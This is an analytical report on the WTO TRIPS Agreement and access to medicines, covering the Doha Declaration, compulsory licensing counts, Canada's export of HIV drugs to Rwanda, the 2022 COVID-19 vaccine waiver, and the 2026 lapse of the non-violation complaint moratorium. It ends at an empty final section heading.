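Governments' freedom to choose the grounds for compulsory licences mattered because many people wrongly believed that a licence could be issued only in an emergency. Correa reads the paragraph on emergencies as covering lasting conditions as well as sudden ones, because it lists HIV/AIDS. He also reads it as requiring a complaining country to prove that no emergency exists.

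A parallel import is a genuine product that someone buys in one country and resells in another without the patent owner's consent. If a company sells a pill for $1 in one country and $3 in a second, an importer can buy it in the first, pay for freight, and still resell it at a profit for less than $3 in the second. Under the legal principle of exhaustion, the patent owner's control over a batch ends once the owner sells it, but each country decides whether a sale abroad counts. South Africa's 1997 law relied on this principle. GAO also reports the drug companies' practical objection that they can offer low prices to poor countries only if the pills stay there.

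The least developed countries made more use of the extra ten years than Correa expected. He thought the extension would have little practical effect because nearly all of them already granted patents on medicines. But a country could use it without repealing its patent law. Its health ministry could write to a supplier, cite paragraph 7 and promise not to enforce the patents on the drugs it was buying. *TRIPS flexibilities help change policy and practice to increase access to medicines* (Dunn, ’t Hoen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 27 of the 33 least developed WTO members examined had invoked the measure by 2009. WTO members have since extended the deadline.

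Paragraph 6 dealt with countries that had no drug factories. Interpretation could not solve their problem, because the limit on exports in Article 31 is too plain. The ministers told the TRIPS Council to find a solution by the end of 2002.

### Whether the declaration changed the law

The United States held that the Doha Declaration was a political statement. Its trade officials told GAO that the declaration did not change obligations under TRIPS or put public health above intellectual property. They said it only clarified flexibilities already in the treaty, which governments should use without unduly harming patent owners. The European Union, Japan and Switzerland supported this view to some extent. Brazil, India and Thailand read the declaration as giving them broad discretion, and GAO found that the disagreement lasted for years.

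Correa thought the declaration was both a strong political statement and a decision with legal effects. He argued that if a TRIPS provision is ambiguous, a panel should now choose the reading that supports public health. The ministers had not cited Article IX or called their text an interpretation, so its force depended largely on the general law of treaties. *The Legal Status of the Doha Declaration on TRIPS and Public Health* (Gathii 2002) therefore examined it under the Vienna Convention.

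A WTO panel took up the question sixteen years later, in the case about Australia's plain packaging for tobacco. KEI's *WTO panel finds 2001 Doha Declaration on the TRIPS Agreement* reproduces the panel's reasoning that a decision of the members counts as a "subsequent agreement" under the Vienna Convention if they adopted it after the treaty and it expresses agreement on how to interpret or apply the treaty. The panel thought that paragraph 5 could meet both conditions, even though the ministers had called their text a declaration. It applied the paragraph to tobacco trademarks, well outside the field of medicines.

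Honduras appealed, arguing that the declaration concerned patents and access to medicines and had no bearing on trademarks. The United States, which was not a party to the dispute, suggested that the appeals body could decide the case without settling the declaration's legal status. In June 2020 the appeals body did so, upholding Australia's law and finding no error in the panel's reasoning "regardless of the legal status of the Doha Declaration", as KEI's *While a major victory for Australia and public health* (2020) reports. The panel had reached its view from Articles 7 and 8 before it turned to the declaration. No appeals body is now sitting, so the declaration's legal status may stay unsettled for a long time.

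So the declaration was partly a renegotiation. Members confirmed their existing right to choose the grounds for a compulsory licence. They also settled a question about emergencies that a panel might have decided either way. Only the later deadline for least developed countries was plainly a new release from an obligation, and TRIPS already entitled those countries to more time on request. Looking back after twenty years in *The Doha Ministerial Declaration on TRIPS and Public Health*, Syam, Munoz and colleagues (2021) also regard the reaffirmation of existing flexibilities as the declaration's main contribution.

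This helps explain why members that could have vetoed the declaration accepted it. A government that regarded the text as a restatement could agree to it without admitting that it had conceded anything, while developing countries could cite it as a victory. But an interpretation can pass as a restatement only where the wording allows it. Nobody can read the twenty-year patent term as ten years, for example. Baker, a law professor, makes a similar point about stricter rules in the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a later trade agreement. Where negotiators have spelled out an extra right for patent owners, a government may be unable to remove it by interpreting the clause in line with Doha.

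Within those limits, WTO tribunals' interpretation of TRIPS has "palpably shifted" since 1995, according to *TRIPS Pluralism* (Gervais, 2021). The narrow ruling against Canada in 2000 and the more generous one for Australia in 2018 are consistent with this, but the two cases concerned different articles, and the declaration is only one possible reason for the shift.

### Counting compulsory licences

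When the ministers adopted the declaration, Médecins Sans Frontières, Oxfam and other campaign groups announced that governments could now override patents without the threat of retribution (Raja, *Health declaration gives green light to put public health first*). Two later attempts to count what governments did produced very different results.

Beall and Kuhn relied mainly on news reports, and found 999 of them by searching an archive of more than 45,000 sources. They identified 34 possible cases of compulsory licensing of medicines between January 1995 and June 2011. They discarded ten, including six in which campaigners had demanded a licence but there was no sign of official support. This left 24 episodes in 17 countries, 16 of them involving HIV drugs. Half of the 24 ended in a compulsory licence, and most of the others ended in a discount or a voluntary licence.

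Beall and Kuhn found no episodes of compulsory licensing before 2001 and five in the months leading up to Doha. The first after Doha was an Egyptian licence for Viagra. Eleven episodes followed between 2003 and 2005, then only seven in the next five and a half years. More than half took place in upper-middle-income countries, and three in the least developed countries. Beall and Kuhn concluded that the Doha effort would probably have a negligible long-term effect on the regular use of compulsory licences and on access to medicines.

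*Medicine procurement and the use of flexibilities* (‘t Hoen, Veraldi and colleagues, 2018) lists 176 instances in 89 countries between 2001 and 2016 in which governments used or considered a measure to obtain cheaper generic medicines. Of these, 100 were compulsory licences, including licences for the government's own use, and governments put 81 of them into effect. In another 40 instances, governments used the measure for least developed countries.

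| | Beall and Kuhn | ‘t Hoen and colleagues | Dunn and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 1995 to June 2011 | 2001 to 2016 | 2001 to 2024 |
| Main evidence | News reports | Procurement papers, licences and official notices | The ‘t Hoen database, extended by a new search |
| Compulsory licences considered, requested or issued | 24 | 100 | 149 |
| Licences issued | 12 | 81 | 91 |

Most of the gap between the first two counts is probably due to their using different evidence. ‘t Hoen and colleagues had been collecting documents since 2007, including unpublished letters from the files of procurement agencies. Most of the licences in those documents were part of routine purchasing and got little publicity, so a search of newspapers would miss them. A third count fits this explanation. *Importance of the intellectual property system in attempting compulsory licensing of pharmaceuticals*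 excluded cases from Mongolia, Pakistan, Papua New Guinea and the Philippines that rested on unpublished documents, and counted 24 countries that had attempted a licence between 1995 and 2014.

Different counting rules widened the gap. Beall and Kuhn treated several drugs in one campaign as a single episode, excluded countries outside the WTO and required evidence of government support. 't Hoen and colleagues also counted requests from outside government, and eight of their hundred licences came from countries outside the WTO. Their data also cover five more years. The larger figure better measures how often health ministries used compulsory licences, while the smaller one measures how often they did so in public, where a foreign government or a company might respond.

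Some did respond, so the campaigners' hope that retribution would end was premature. After India licensed a cancer drug in 2012, the US trade office opened a special review of the country's policies. When Colombia considered a licence for the leukaemia drug imatinib in 2016, US officials threatened to withdraw money from its peace process, according to 't Hoen and colleagues. The reaction to Thailand was milder. GAO reports that American trade officials acknowledged the country's right to license medicines and objected only to a lack of transparency.

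In the newest count, high-income countries accounted for 15 per cent of instances between 2005 and 2014 but 54 per cent between 2015 and 2024, as patients there demanded expensive drugs for cancer and rare diseases. Governments carried out about 70 per cent of the licences proposed before 2017, but 12 of the 36 proposed since then, with nine still pending. In 23 of the 49 cases that ended without a compulsory licence, the patent owner had offered a discount, a donation or a voluntary licence. Dunn and colleagues take this as evidence that the threat of a licence alone has value.

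### The fall in HIV drug prices

In 2000, the patent owners charged more than $10,000 per patient for a year's treatment with three HIV drugs. In February 2001, the Indian company Cipla offered Médecins Sans Frontières a similar combination for $350, about 97 per cent less. The ministers met in Doha nine months later, so their declaration cannot have caused this first and largest fall in price.

Cipla could make the drugs because India was still in its transition period and did not yet grant patents on medicines themselves. Much of what people sometimes credit to Doha was therefore due to the delay negotiators wrote into the treaty in 1994. By 2008 generic drugs, mostly from India, made up 95 per cent by volume of the HIV medicines that donors paid for.

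Donor funding also grew over the same years. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria started soon after Doha, and in 2003 the United States created the President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief, with $15 billion over five years. In 2002 roughly 300,000 of the 11 million adults who needed HIV treatment received it, or about 2.7 per cent. By 2010 coverage had reached 47 per cent. ’t Hoen and colleagues think the increase in funding largely explains why governments used TRIPS flexibilities more often after 2003.

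The declaration could still have helped by making it safer to buy the cheap drugs. The drugs were patented in many African countries, though not in India, and patent owners had threatened legal action against agencies that supplied generic versions. The agencies wanted written assurances before they imported anything, and governments could now base these on Doha. The Global Fund also encouraged the countries it financed to use the flexibilities the ministers had affirmed. Some governments wrote that no relevant patent existed in their territory. 't Hoen and colleagues found 26 such letters and established that a patent did exist in 22 of the cases. Suppliers delivered the drugs anyway, which suggests that a general tolerance of generic HIV medicines mattered as well as the legal position.

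*The Effects of Compulsory Licensing* (Martin‐Bassols, Serra‐Burriel and Vokinger, 2026) is the best test of how licences affected prices. It covers 39 compulsory licences for 21 HIV drugs in 11 countries between 2002 and 2022, with 61 other countries for comparison. It uses difference-in-differences, which compares the price change after a licence with the change elsewhere over the same period. If a drug fell from $10 to $6 in a country with a licence and from $10 to $8 in the others, the estimated effect of the licence would be $2 of the $4 fall. This estimate is valid only if prices would have moved in parallel without the licences, and the trends before the licences were broadly consistent with that.

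They estimated that a licence lowered prices by 0.19 of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely values vary) and raised sales by 0.21. These effects are moderate, and the price estimate is uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.36. Thailand issued 20 of the 39 licences, and in the remaining countries the effect on sales was too small to distinguish from zero. The data exclude government tenders and donors' purchases, through which many poor countries obtained their HIV drugs.

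The results support the claim that compulsory licences made HIV drugs cheaper and more available in commercial markets. They are weaker evidence of Doha's effect, because all the observations come from after the declaration and nobody knows how many of the licences governments would have issued without it. Beall and Kuhn also could not separate its influence from that of the campaign for HIV treatment. Their data include no licences from before 2001, which suggests that the political climate changed that year, but the change had begun before the ministers met.

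### Whether patents were the main barrier

The research-based drug industry has long argued that poverty and weak health systems, rather than patents, are the main reasons that poor people go without medicines. A 2004 study by Attaran, summarised by Beall and Kuhn, gave this view its strongest numerical support. Only about 5 per cent of the medicines on WHO's list of essential drugs were recent enough to be patented, and companies had often chosen not to patent those in small, poor markets. Counting each drug in each country as one case, Attaran found a patent in 1.4 per cent of cases.

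Beall and Kuhn's findings lend this some support. They found no compulsory licences for malaria, drug-resistant tuberculosis or sepsis, and they doubted that a lack of factories was the only thing holding poor countries back. Martin‐Bassols and colleagues observed that sales rose more gradually than prices fell, and suggested that adding clinics and staff and approving generic drugs took time.

But HIV drugs were the main exception in Attaran's study, and they were the reason for the dispute. They made up most of the medicines that were both essential and under patent, so an average across the whole list is a poor guide to patents on HIV drugs. Counting patents on listed drugs may also understate the problem for other diseases, because WHO considers price when compiling the list. In 2023 its expert committee declined to add several effective cancer medicines because they cost too much, so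 the count would leave them out.

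## Changing a rule by amendment or waiver: medicine exports and COVID-19 vaccines

Members could not remove the limit on medicine exports by interpreting TRIPS differently, so they had to change the rule. They suspended the limit with a waiver in 2003 and agreed in 2005 to make the change permanent by amending the treaty. In 2022 they granted another waiver, for COVID-19 vaccines. Governments have hardly used either change. The export system has supplied only one order of medicine since 2003, and by the end of 2025 no government had told the WTO that it was using the vaccine waiver.

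### Why a country without factories needed two licences

A patent applies only in the country that granted it, so an exported medicine may be under patent in both the exporting and the importing country. Suppose Rwanda's health ministry wants a drug that a company has patented in both Rwanda and Canada, and Rwanda has no factory able to make it. The ministry can issue a compulsory licence to import the drug, but that licence has no force in Canada. A Canadian factory would need a separate licence from the Canadian government, and Article 31(f) of TRIPS requires production under that licence to be predominantly for the Canadian market. If "predominantly" means more than half, a factory that made 10 million tablets would have to sell more than 5 million of them in Canada, even if Canadians needed far fewer.

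For years, countries could avoid this problem by buying medicines from India. Hestermeyer (2007), in *Canadian-made Drugs for Rwanda*, explains that this solution would not last because India began to patent medicines in 2005. Its factories could still export many older medicines, but they would need an Indian compulsory licence to export a newly patented one, and Article 31(f) would limit those exports too.

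### The export system of 2003

Members agreed on a solution on 30 August 2003, 21 months after Doha and eight months after the ministers' deadline. The General Council, which acts for the Ministerial Conference between its meetings, waived Article 31(f) for exports of medicines to countries that could not make them. Under the waiver, the importing country does not have to pay the patent owner if the exporting country has already done so. Countries in a regional trade group can also pass the medicines on to one another if at least half of them are least developed.

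Members attached detailed conditions, which the WTO's *Amendment of the TRIPS Agreement* (2005) later copied into the treaty almost unchanged:

1. The importing country tells the TRIPS Council that it intends to use the system. It does this only once, and least developed countries can skip it.
2. For each purchase, the importing country notifies the council of the product and the quantity it expects to need. Unless it is a least developed country, it must also confirm that it cannot make enough of the product itself. If the product is under patent there, it confirms that it has issued a compulsory licence or will do so.
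3. The exporting country issues a licence for no more than the amount needed, and the factory must export everything it makes under the licence to the countries that gave notice.
4. The factory labels or marks the product to show that it comes from the system. It should also use special packaging, colours or shapes if this is feasible and does not raise the price much. Before shipping, it posts the quantities and distinguishing features on a website.
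5. The exporting country notifies the council of the licence, including its holder, quantity, destination and duration.

The exporting country also has to ensure that the patent owner receives a payment that takes into account the medicine's value to the importing country. The WTO does not have to approve any of the notices. Most of the conditions guard against diversion, in which someone buys cheap medicine meant for a poor country and resells it in a richer one. Australia, Canada, the European Union, Iceland, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland and the United States declared that they would not import under the system.

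Governments grant compulsory licences under national law, so an exporting country has to change its patent law before its factories can use the system. Canada did so in May 2004, and the new law took effect a year later. The law also set conditions that the WTO did not require. A factory could export only products on an official list, Health Canada (the national drug regulator) had to review each product, and a licence lasted only two years.

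### Canada's shipment to Rwanda

Médecins Sans Frontières wanted to test the Canadian law, and in December 2004 Apotex, a Canadian maker of generic drugs, agreed to take part. Apotex developed TriAvir, a tablet that combined three HIV drugs. Nine Canadian patents related to those drugs. The official list did not include combination tablets, so the government amended it in September 2005. Health Canada completed its review of the tablet in mid-2006.

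Apotex now had a product, but it could not get an export licence until an importing country came forward, and Médecins Sans Frontières could not find a government willing to be named. Hestermeyer suggests that the criticism of Brazil and Thailand over their compulsory licences may have deterred governments. Rwanda finally expressed interest in May 2007.

Canada later set out what followed in a statement to the TRIPS Council, which Knowledge Ecology International's *Canada’s Intervention to TRIPS Council* (2010) reproduces.

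| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 13 July 2007 | Apotex asks the patent owners for voluntary licences, as Canadian law requires |
| 19 July 2007 | Rwanda notifies the WTO of its intention to import TriAvir |
| 4 September 2007 | Apotex applies for a compulsory licence |
| 19 September 2007 | Canada grants the licence |
| 4 October 2007 | Canada notifies the WTO |
| October 2007 to May 2008 | Rwanda holds a public tender, which Apotex wins |
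| September 2008 | Apotex ships 6,785,000 tablets |
| September 2009 | Apotex ships another 7,628,000 tablets |

In its notice, Rwanda said it expected to need 260,000 packs over two years (Gerhardsen, 2007, *Rwanda Pioneers Use of WTO Patent Flexibility for HIV/AIDS Medicine*). At 60 tablets a pack, that is 15.6 million tablets, the same quantity as in the Canadian Intellectual Property Office's *Authorization under Section 21.04 of the Patent Act* (2007). At two tablets a day, this would treat about 21,000 people for a year. The licence covered all nine patents and allowed exports only to Rwanda. As a least developed country, Rwanda did not have to show that it lacked factories. It said it would not enforce any patents on the drug within its territory.

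According to the Government of Canada's *Anti-diversionary Measures*, the tablets had to carry the letters "XCL" and differ clearly in colour from the version sold in Canada. Their labels also needed an export tracking number and a statement that the product was not for sale in Canada. Apotex shipped about 14.4 million tablets in all, 92 per cent of the permitted quantity, and sent the second batch in the month the licence was due to expire.

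Canada told the TRIPS Council that the case showed that the system was efficient. Canada's export procedure had taken just over two months, from the request for voluntary licences to the compulsory licence. Before that, Apotex had waited about a year for a customer, and afterwards Rwanda's tender took eight months. But Apotex's president, Jack Kay, said in the company's *Canadian-Made Life-Saving HIV/AIDS Drug Heading to Africa* (2008) that no other company had tried to use the Canadian system because it was too complex and a company had to repeat the process for every country's request.

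Canada's dates are reasonable evidence against the charge that its officials were slow. But the wait for a customer was partly due to the system's design. A government had to make its request public before any factory could get a licence to supply it, so a government that feared pressure from drug companies or those companies' home countries had reason to delay or avoid making a request.

Rwanda also had a cheaper alternative. In July 2007 Apotex proposed to sell the tablets at cost, for $0.405 each, while a similar Indian tablet was available for $0.14. At those prices, the full order would have cost about $6.3 million from Canada and $2.2 million from India. Apotex later won an international tender, so its final price may have been lower. India's new patent law did not yet affect the Indian tablet, so Rwanda could have imported it without using the export system. The test showed that a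 company could complete the procedure, but it did not involve the kind of new drug for which countries would need the procedure.

No second order has followed. The WTO's *Annual Report on Notifications and Other Information Flows* (2026) lists every notice under the system. Apart from those by Rwanda and Canada, the only notices are from Bolivia and Antigua and Barbuda, both in 2021. Each said it intended to import, and Bolivia also gave notice of a specific need, but no exporting country has given notice of a licence to meet that need.

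### The amendment and the two versions of TRIPS

In December 2005, before anyone had used the waiver, members agreed to write its terms into the treaty as a new Article 31bis. A 2015 WTO speech explained that an amendment would provide legal certainty by putting the export system on the same footing as the other health provisions in TRIPS. The gain was modest, because the waiver was already set to last for each member until the amendment took effect for that member.

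Members had until 1 December 2007 to accept the amendment. By late November 2007, only 12 of the 151 members had done so, and the General Council then extended the deadline nine times. The amendment took effect on 23 January 2017, more than eleven years after members agreed on it. Intellectual Property Watch (2017) reported that five acceptances in the preceding days had taken the total past the required two thirds.

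Governments had little reason to ratify the amendment quickly, because they could keep using the waiver in the meantime. According to Intellectual Property Watch (2016), some academics, health campaigners and generic drug makers also criticized the amendment, arguing that the waiver did not work and that a better solution would be harder to reach if it became permanent.

The amended TRIPS text applies to members that have accepted it and will apply to countries that join the WTO later. Members that have not accepted it keep the original text and the 2003 waiver. Trade β Blog points out that this makes no practical difference to medicine imports, since both groups can use the same system.

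The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, reported in February 2026 that 25 members had still not accepted the amendment, so 141 of the 166 had. The total has probably risen slightly, because in November 2026 the TRIPS Council noted recent ratifications and Vanuatu was about to deposit its own.

The amendment requires the council to review the export system every year. The South Centre reports that these reviews have not examined why countries do not use the system, and wants the council to investigate this instead of routinely giving members more time to ratify. Members have therefore had a yearly opportunity to correct the system since 2017, but have used the reviews mainly to record notices and acceptances.

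### The COVID-19 proposal of 2020

India and South Africa asked for a much broader waiver on 2 October 2020. No COVID-19 vaccine was on the market yet, but developed countries with 13 per cent of the world's population had already secured 51 per cent of the supply through advance purchases, according to *From Necessity to Flexibility*. The proposal, *Waiver from Certain Provisions of the TRIPS Agreement* (2020), covered products for preventing, containing or treating the disease. It would have suspended trade secret protection as well as patents, which mattered because a patent rarely contains everything a manufacturer needs to know to make a vaccine.

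Most developing countries supported the proposal. Think Global Health reports that many developed countries opposed it at first because they thought it unnecessary and likely to do harm. In May 2021 the United States announced its support for a waiver for vaccines. That month 62 members submitted a revised text, described in Knowledge Ecology International's *62 WTO members submit revised proposal on a waiver* (2021).

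The United States, the European Union, India and South Africa then negotiated a compromise. The WTO's director-general presented it to the TRIPS Council in May 2022, and on 17 June, more than 20 months after the original request, ministers adopted a decision based on it. The process was much faster than the amendment and about as fast as the 2003 waiver, but slow for a pandemic.

| | Proposal of October 2020 | Decision of June 2022 |
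|---|---|---|
| Products | Vaccines, treatments, tests and other products for dealing with COVID-19 | Vaccines, with the ingredients and processes needed to make them |
| Rights | Patents, copyright, industrial designs and trade secrets | Patents |
| Countries | All WTO members | Developing countries, though those already able to make the vaccines were encouraged to opt out |
| Duration | Left open, though the 2021 revision asked for at least three years | Five years, until 17 June 2027, unless members extend it |

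### What the 2022 decision allowed

Correa and Syam point out that the decision waives only the export limit in Article 31(f). A developing country can export any share of the COVID-19 vaccines it makes under a compulsory licence, but only to other developing countries. Knowledge Ecology International's *The June 17, 2022 WTO Ministerial Decision on the TRIPS Agreement* (2022) called this a "narrow and temporary exception to an export restriction, not a waiver".

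Most of the rest of the WTO's *Ministerial Decision on the TRIPS Agreement* (2022) clarifies existing rights. A government may authorise production by executive order, even if its law has no compulsory licence system. It need not ask the patent owner first, and it may consider the humanitarian purpose of a vaccine programme when it sets the owner's payment. The decision also confirms that the rules protecting companies' test data do not prevent a government from quickly approving a vaccine made this way. These points could reassure a cautious official, but TRIPS already let a government proceed without asking the owner in an emergency. Knowledge Ecology International also warned that restating such rights for one disease might make them look exceptional.

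The procedure is simpler than the one Apotex followed. An importing country does not have to announce the quantity it needs before production starts, and the factory does not have to limit its output to that amount. The decision sets no rules on colours or labels. The producing country reports its licence after granting it and can add the quantities and destinations once it knows them. A country that imports vaccines under the decision must still make reasonable efforts to stop their re-export.

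Ministers gave themselves six months to decide whether to include tests and treatments. They had not extended coverage to either when the deadline passed in December 2022, and the WTO's 2026 report on notifications still describes the decision as one about vaccines. By late 2022 vaccines were far easier to obtain than when India and South Africa made their proposal, so extending the decision to newer products such as antiviral pills might have been more useful than the original decision.

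Governments are supposed to report any measure they take under the decision, and the same WTO report lists none up to the end of 2025. Members discussed this record at the TRIPS Council on 12 and 13 November 2026. According to the WTO's *Members review LDC support, discuss public health and small business IP assistance* (2026), some members called the decision too limited and too late. One blamed its limited use on "bureaucratic burdens". Others argued that strong intellectual property protection had helped companies develop vaccines quickly, and wanted to study examples of voluntary licences and partnerships.

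### Why countries made so little use of the changes

Hestermeyer argues that the export system is too cumbersome to work, mainly because it gives generic drug makers so little reason to take part. A company has to develop a product, get it approved and give it a distinctive appearance, but may then make only the amount that one country has requested. It cannot sell any surplus elsewhere to recover its costs. Several importing countries can combine their orders, which would help, but each must be willing to give public notice. In 2007 the head of the European Generic Medicines Association told a European Parliament hearing that companies in Europe were unlikely to use the system.

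Defenders of the system reply that a right can be valuable even if nobody uses it, because patent owners have often offered discounts or voluntary licences when governments threatened compulsory ones. Canada made a related argument in 2010, when it told the TRIPS Council that new international purchasing schemes had given countries other ways to obtain medicines since 2003.

The bargaining argument is weaker for the export system than for compulsory licences in general, because the threat is less believable. Brazil could threaten to make a drug in its own factories, but a country without factories would have to find a foreign company and a foreign government willing to help. Apotex's first shipment left nearly four years after it agreed to make the drug. Canada did not name any country in its statement that obtained a better price by threatening to use the system.

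It is harder to tell how many countries needed the system. They had little reason to use it while India could export most HIV drugs freely. Demand should have grown as India began to patent newer medicines, yet only Bolivia has since notified a specific order. This fits Hestermeyer's explanation better than the claim that all is well, although voluntary licences may have met some of the demand. In July 2026, Knowledge Ecology International's *WIPO General Assembly 2026* (2026) still raised the issue of limits on exports under compulsory licences, so at least some campaigners think the problem remains.

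Paperwork explains less about the vaccine decision, since members had simplified the procedure and still recorded no use. The decision's timing and its omission of trade secrets probably mattered more. A company that wants to copy a complex vaccine usually needs help from the original maker, and a patent licence alone does not oblige the maker to give it. A voluntary licence can include that help. AstraZeneca, for example, licensed the Serum Institute of India to make its vaccine in 2020, before any regulator had approved it.

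But voluntary licences require the owner's consent, and the case for them is stronger for 2022 than for 2021. In early 2021, many poor countries could not buy enough vaccine. If a government's manufacturers could not get a licence at that time, it had no waiver to use because members were still negotiating it.

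## How concessions expired or were bargained away

The 2022 vaccine decision ends on 17 June 2027 unless WTO members agree to extend it. If they do not, the old limit on exports applies again. Because the WTO decides by consensus, this default favours governments that want the limit back. They only have to withhold their consent, while a government that wants an extension has to persuade every other member or offer them something in return.

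The concessions that developing countries won have quite different defaults:

| Concession | When it ends | If members agree on nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Export waiver of 2003 | When the amendment takes effect for the member concerned | The waiver continues |
| Vaccine decision of 2022 | 17 June 2027 | The export limit returns |
| General exemption for least developed countries (LDCs) | 1 July 2034, or earlier if the country leaves the UN list | The country must apply TRIPS in full |
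| Promise not to bring "non-violation" complaints | At the next ministerial conference, unless ministers renew it | The promise lapses |

The export waiver is the most secure of these because members need not do anything to keep it. The other three need a new agreement each time they are renewed, which gives a reluctant government the chance to ask for something in exchange.

### Deadlines for the least developed countries

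TRIPS originally gave least developed countries until the end of 2005 to comply. WTO members extended the deadline to 1 July 2013 and then to 1 July 2021, as Managing IP's *Poorest countries granted TRIPs extension* reported. On 29 June 2021, they extended it again, to 1 July 2034, according to the UN's *WTO members agree to extend TRIPS transition period for LDCs* (2021). The separate exemption for medicines, which ministers at Doha had set to end in 2016, now runs until 1 January 2033.

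LDCs have never lost a renewal, and the latest extension was the longest. It helped that the treaty entitles them to more time on request, but it does not say how much, so they have had to bargain over the length every time. In the 2021 talks Chad asked, on behalf of the group, for an exemption lasting as long as a country remained an LDC and for 12 years afterwards. OECD Development Matters' *Least Developed Countries have 13 years to meet global trade rules* (2021) notes that high-income members have never met the group's demands in full. Bangladesh's ambassador, Md Mustafizur Rahman, told The Business Standard, in *TRIPS transition for LDCs extended by 13 years*, that the United States and the European Union had been especially reluctant. He said Bangladesh wanted a long extension so that LDCs would not have to keep renegotiating.

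The exemption also ends as soon as a country leaves the LDC category, as the South Centre (2021) noted in regretting the decision's limited scope. This condition matters most to Bangladesh, which has a large generic drug industry and was due to leave the list on 24 November 2026, more than seven years before the general deadline. Less than four weeks before that date, the UN General Assembly postponed Bangladesh's departure to 24 November 2029 and also gave Nepal three more years (Xinhua, *UN grants Bangladesh 3-year extension for LDC graduation*, 2026). Bangladesh thus kept its TRIPS exemption through a vote at the UN, where no single WTO member could have blocked it.

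At the WTO, LDCs have not yet secured similar help for countries that leave the list. Ministers failed to agree on it in March 2026. In July the EU said it would keep discussing it but opposed a hard October deadline, according to *EU Statement at the General Council, 14-15 July 2026* (2026), published by the EU's diplomatic service.

### Complaints about measures that break no rule

Most WTO complaints allege that a government has broken a rule, but a non-violation complaint alleges that a government has kept to the rules and still deprived another member of a benefit it could reasonably expect from the treaty. Suppose a country promises to cut its tariff on shoes from 20 per cent to 5 per cent, then pays its own shoemakers a subsidy that offsets the cut. Foreign shoemakers lose the sales they expected from the tariff cut, even if the subsidy is legal. If their government wins the case,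 the usual remedy is compensation, and the other country does not have to withdraw the subsidy. A "situation" complaint, which is even rarer, does not have to identify any government measure.

The benefit a country expects from TRIPS is harder to identify, because the agreement sets minimum standards and does not open particular markets. In an example quoted in the blog post *The Future of the TRIPS Agreement Non-Violation / Situation Complaint Moratorium*, Colombia told the WTO's General Council that one rich country had used price controls to cut patients' monthly insulin costs from $400 to $35. A price cap leaves the patent on a medicine intact, but the patent owner's government could argue that the cap takes away the income the patent was supposed to bring.

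That argument would probably fail. In a dispute over photographic film in Japan, a WTO panel held that a country cannot complain about a measure it could reasonably have anticipated when it negotiated the concession. Price controls on medicines are so common that few governments could claim to be surprised by them. But defending a case is expensive even for a government that expects to win, and no panel has decided how the test applies to patents.

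TRIPS negotiators could not agree on whether to allow these complaints. Article 64 ruled them out for five years and required the TRIPS Council to recommend their "scope and modalities", meaning which complaints members could bring and how. The council never did. From the 2001 Doha conference onwards, ministers renewed a moratorium, under which members promised not to bring such complaints in the meantime. Gervais (2026), in *The TRIPS non-violation moratorium has expired*, calls it the most reliably renewed instrument in the WTO system. The moratorium lapsed on 30 March 2026, when the 14th Ministerial Conference closed in Yaoundé, Cameroon.

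### The link to customs duties on digital trade

Most members wanted to keep the moratorium. A South Centre brief of April 2026 lists Australia, Canada, the EU, Japan, New Zealand and South Korea among the developed members that had supported extending it or permanently banning the complaints. The United States and Switzerland were the moratorium's main opponents. Because renewal required consensus, either could have ended it at any earlier conference, but they had always let it continue.

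The United States cared more about a separate moratorium, which it wanted to make permanent. Under that moratorium, members had agreed since 1998 not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions such as downloaded books. Several developing countries objected because they might want the revenue or the freedom to regulate. Early in the conference, some of them proposed that the two moratoria last equally long, according to *World Trade Organization 14th Ministerial Conference Outcomes*, by the research institute IISD. That way, if they had to accept a longer ban on digital duties, they would also get longer protection from non-violation complaints.

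A compromise to extend both the TRIPS and digital moratoriums until 31 December 2030 nearly passed. In *WTO General Council Meeting* (2026), Joseph Barloon, the US ambassador to the WTO, said that his government considered the TRIPS moratorium harmful but had agreed to extend it for as long as the digital one. He said that 164 members supported the package and two did not. The US trade office named the two as Brazil and Turkey in its *Press Release Regarding the WTO's 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026). They objected to the length of the digital moratorium, but their objection blocked the whole package.

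Members kept the offer open until the General Council met in May, but still could not agree. Barloon then announced that the TRIPS moratorium "will not be resurrected" and that members could proceed with complaints. Kanth (2026) reported for the Third World Network, a campaign group, that Turkey later dropped its objection, leaving Brazil alone in insisting on a two-year extension of the digital moratorium. Brazil had also supported the legal argument against non-violation complaints, so its stand on digital duties deprived it of a protection it wanted.

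Linking the two issues was still a reasonable strategy. It got the United States to accept nearly five more years of a moratorium it had wanted to end, and without the link, the United States might have refused any extension. But the link also meant that a dispute over downloads could end a concession on medicines that almost every member was willing to renew.

### Whether members may now bring complaints

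Members disagree about the legal effect of the lapse. According to the South Centre, the complaints remain inadmissible because Article 64 requires ministers to decide on their scope and modalities by consensus, and ministers have never done so. On this view, the moratorium was a political promise in addition to this legal bar. Hungary, speaking for a group of central European countries, made the same argument in 1999, before the original five years ended.

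The United States and Switzerland interpret the article the opposite way. They argue that TRIPS adopted the WTO's ordinary dispute rules and temporarily suspended only those on non-violation complaints. In their view, the right to bring such complaints took effect when the suspension ended. Gervais agrees that members now have this right, although he doubts that many complaints could succeed.

The dispute is about whether consensus is needed to allow complaints or to ban them. If the South Centre is correct, the United States cannot bring a complaint until every member accepts the terms, so any opponent can keep the ban in place indefinitely. The United States holds that complaints are already allowed, which would let it veto any attempt to ban them again.

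The wording of Article 64 seems to favour the American reading. It excludes the complaints "for a period of five years" and requires consensus to extend that period, which suggests that the exclusion ends if members do not extend it. The South Centre's best reply is that most members have consistently understood the article differently, and treaty law gives some weight to how the parties apply a text. But that practice is weaker evidence because two members have objected to it throughout. The South Centre accepts in its brief that a panel might not adopt its reading.

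Members also disagree about whether they can still settle the matter under Article 64. Gervais thinks this route has closed, which he regrets because a decision under the article would have bound every member without ratification. The South Centre maintains that the council's instructions still stand. When the council met in April 2026, Bangladesh, Colombia and India noted that the subject was no longer a standing item on its agenda. According to participants cited in *WTO: Broad support for Bangladesh, Colombia, India* (Kanth, 2026), the United States and the WTO's staff apparently said that it could not be one.

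### How much the lapse matters

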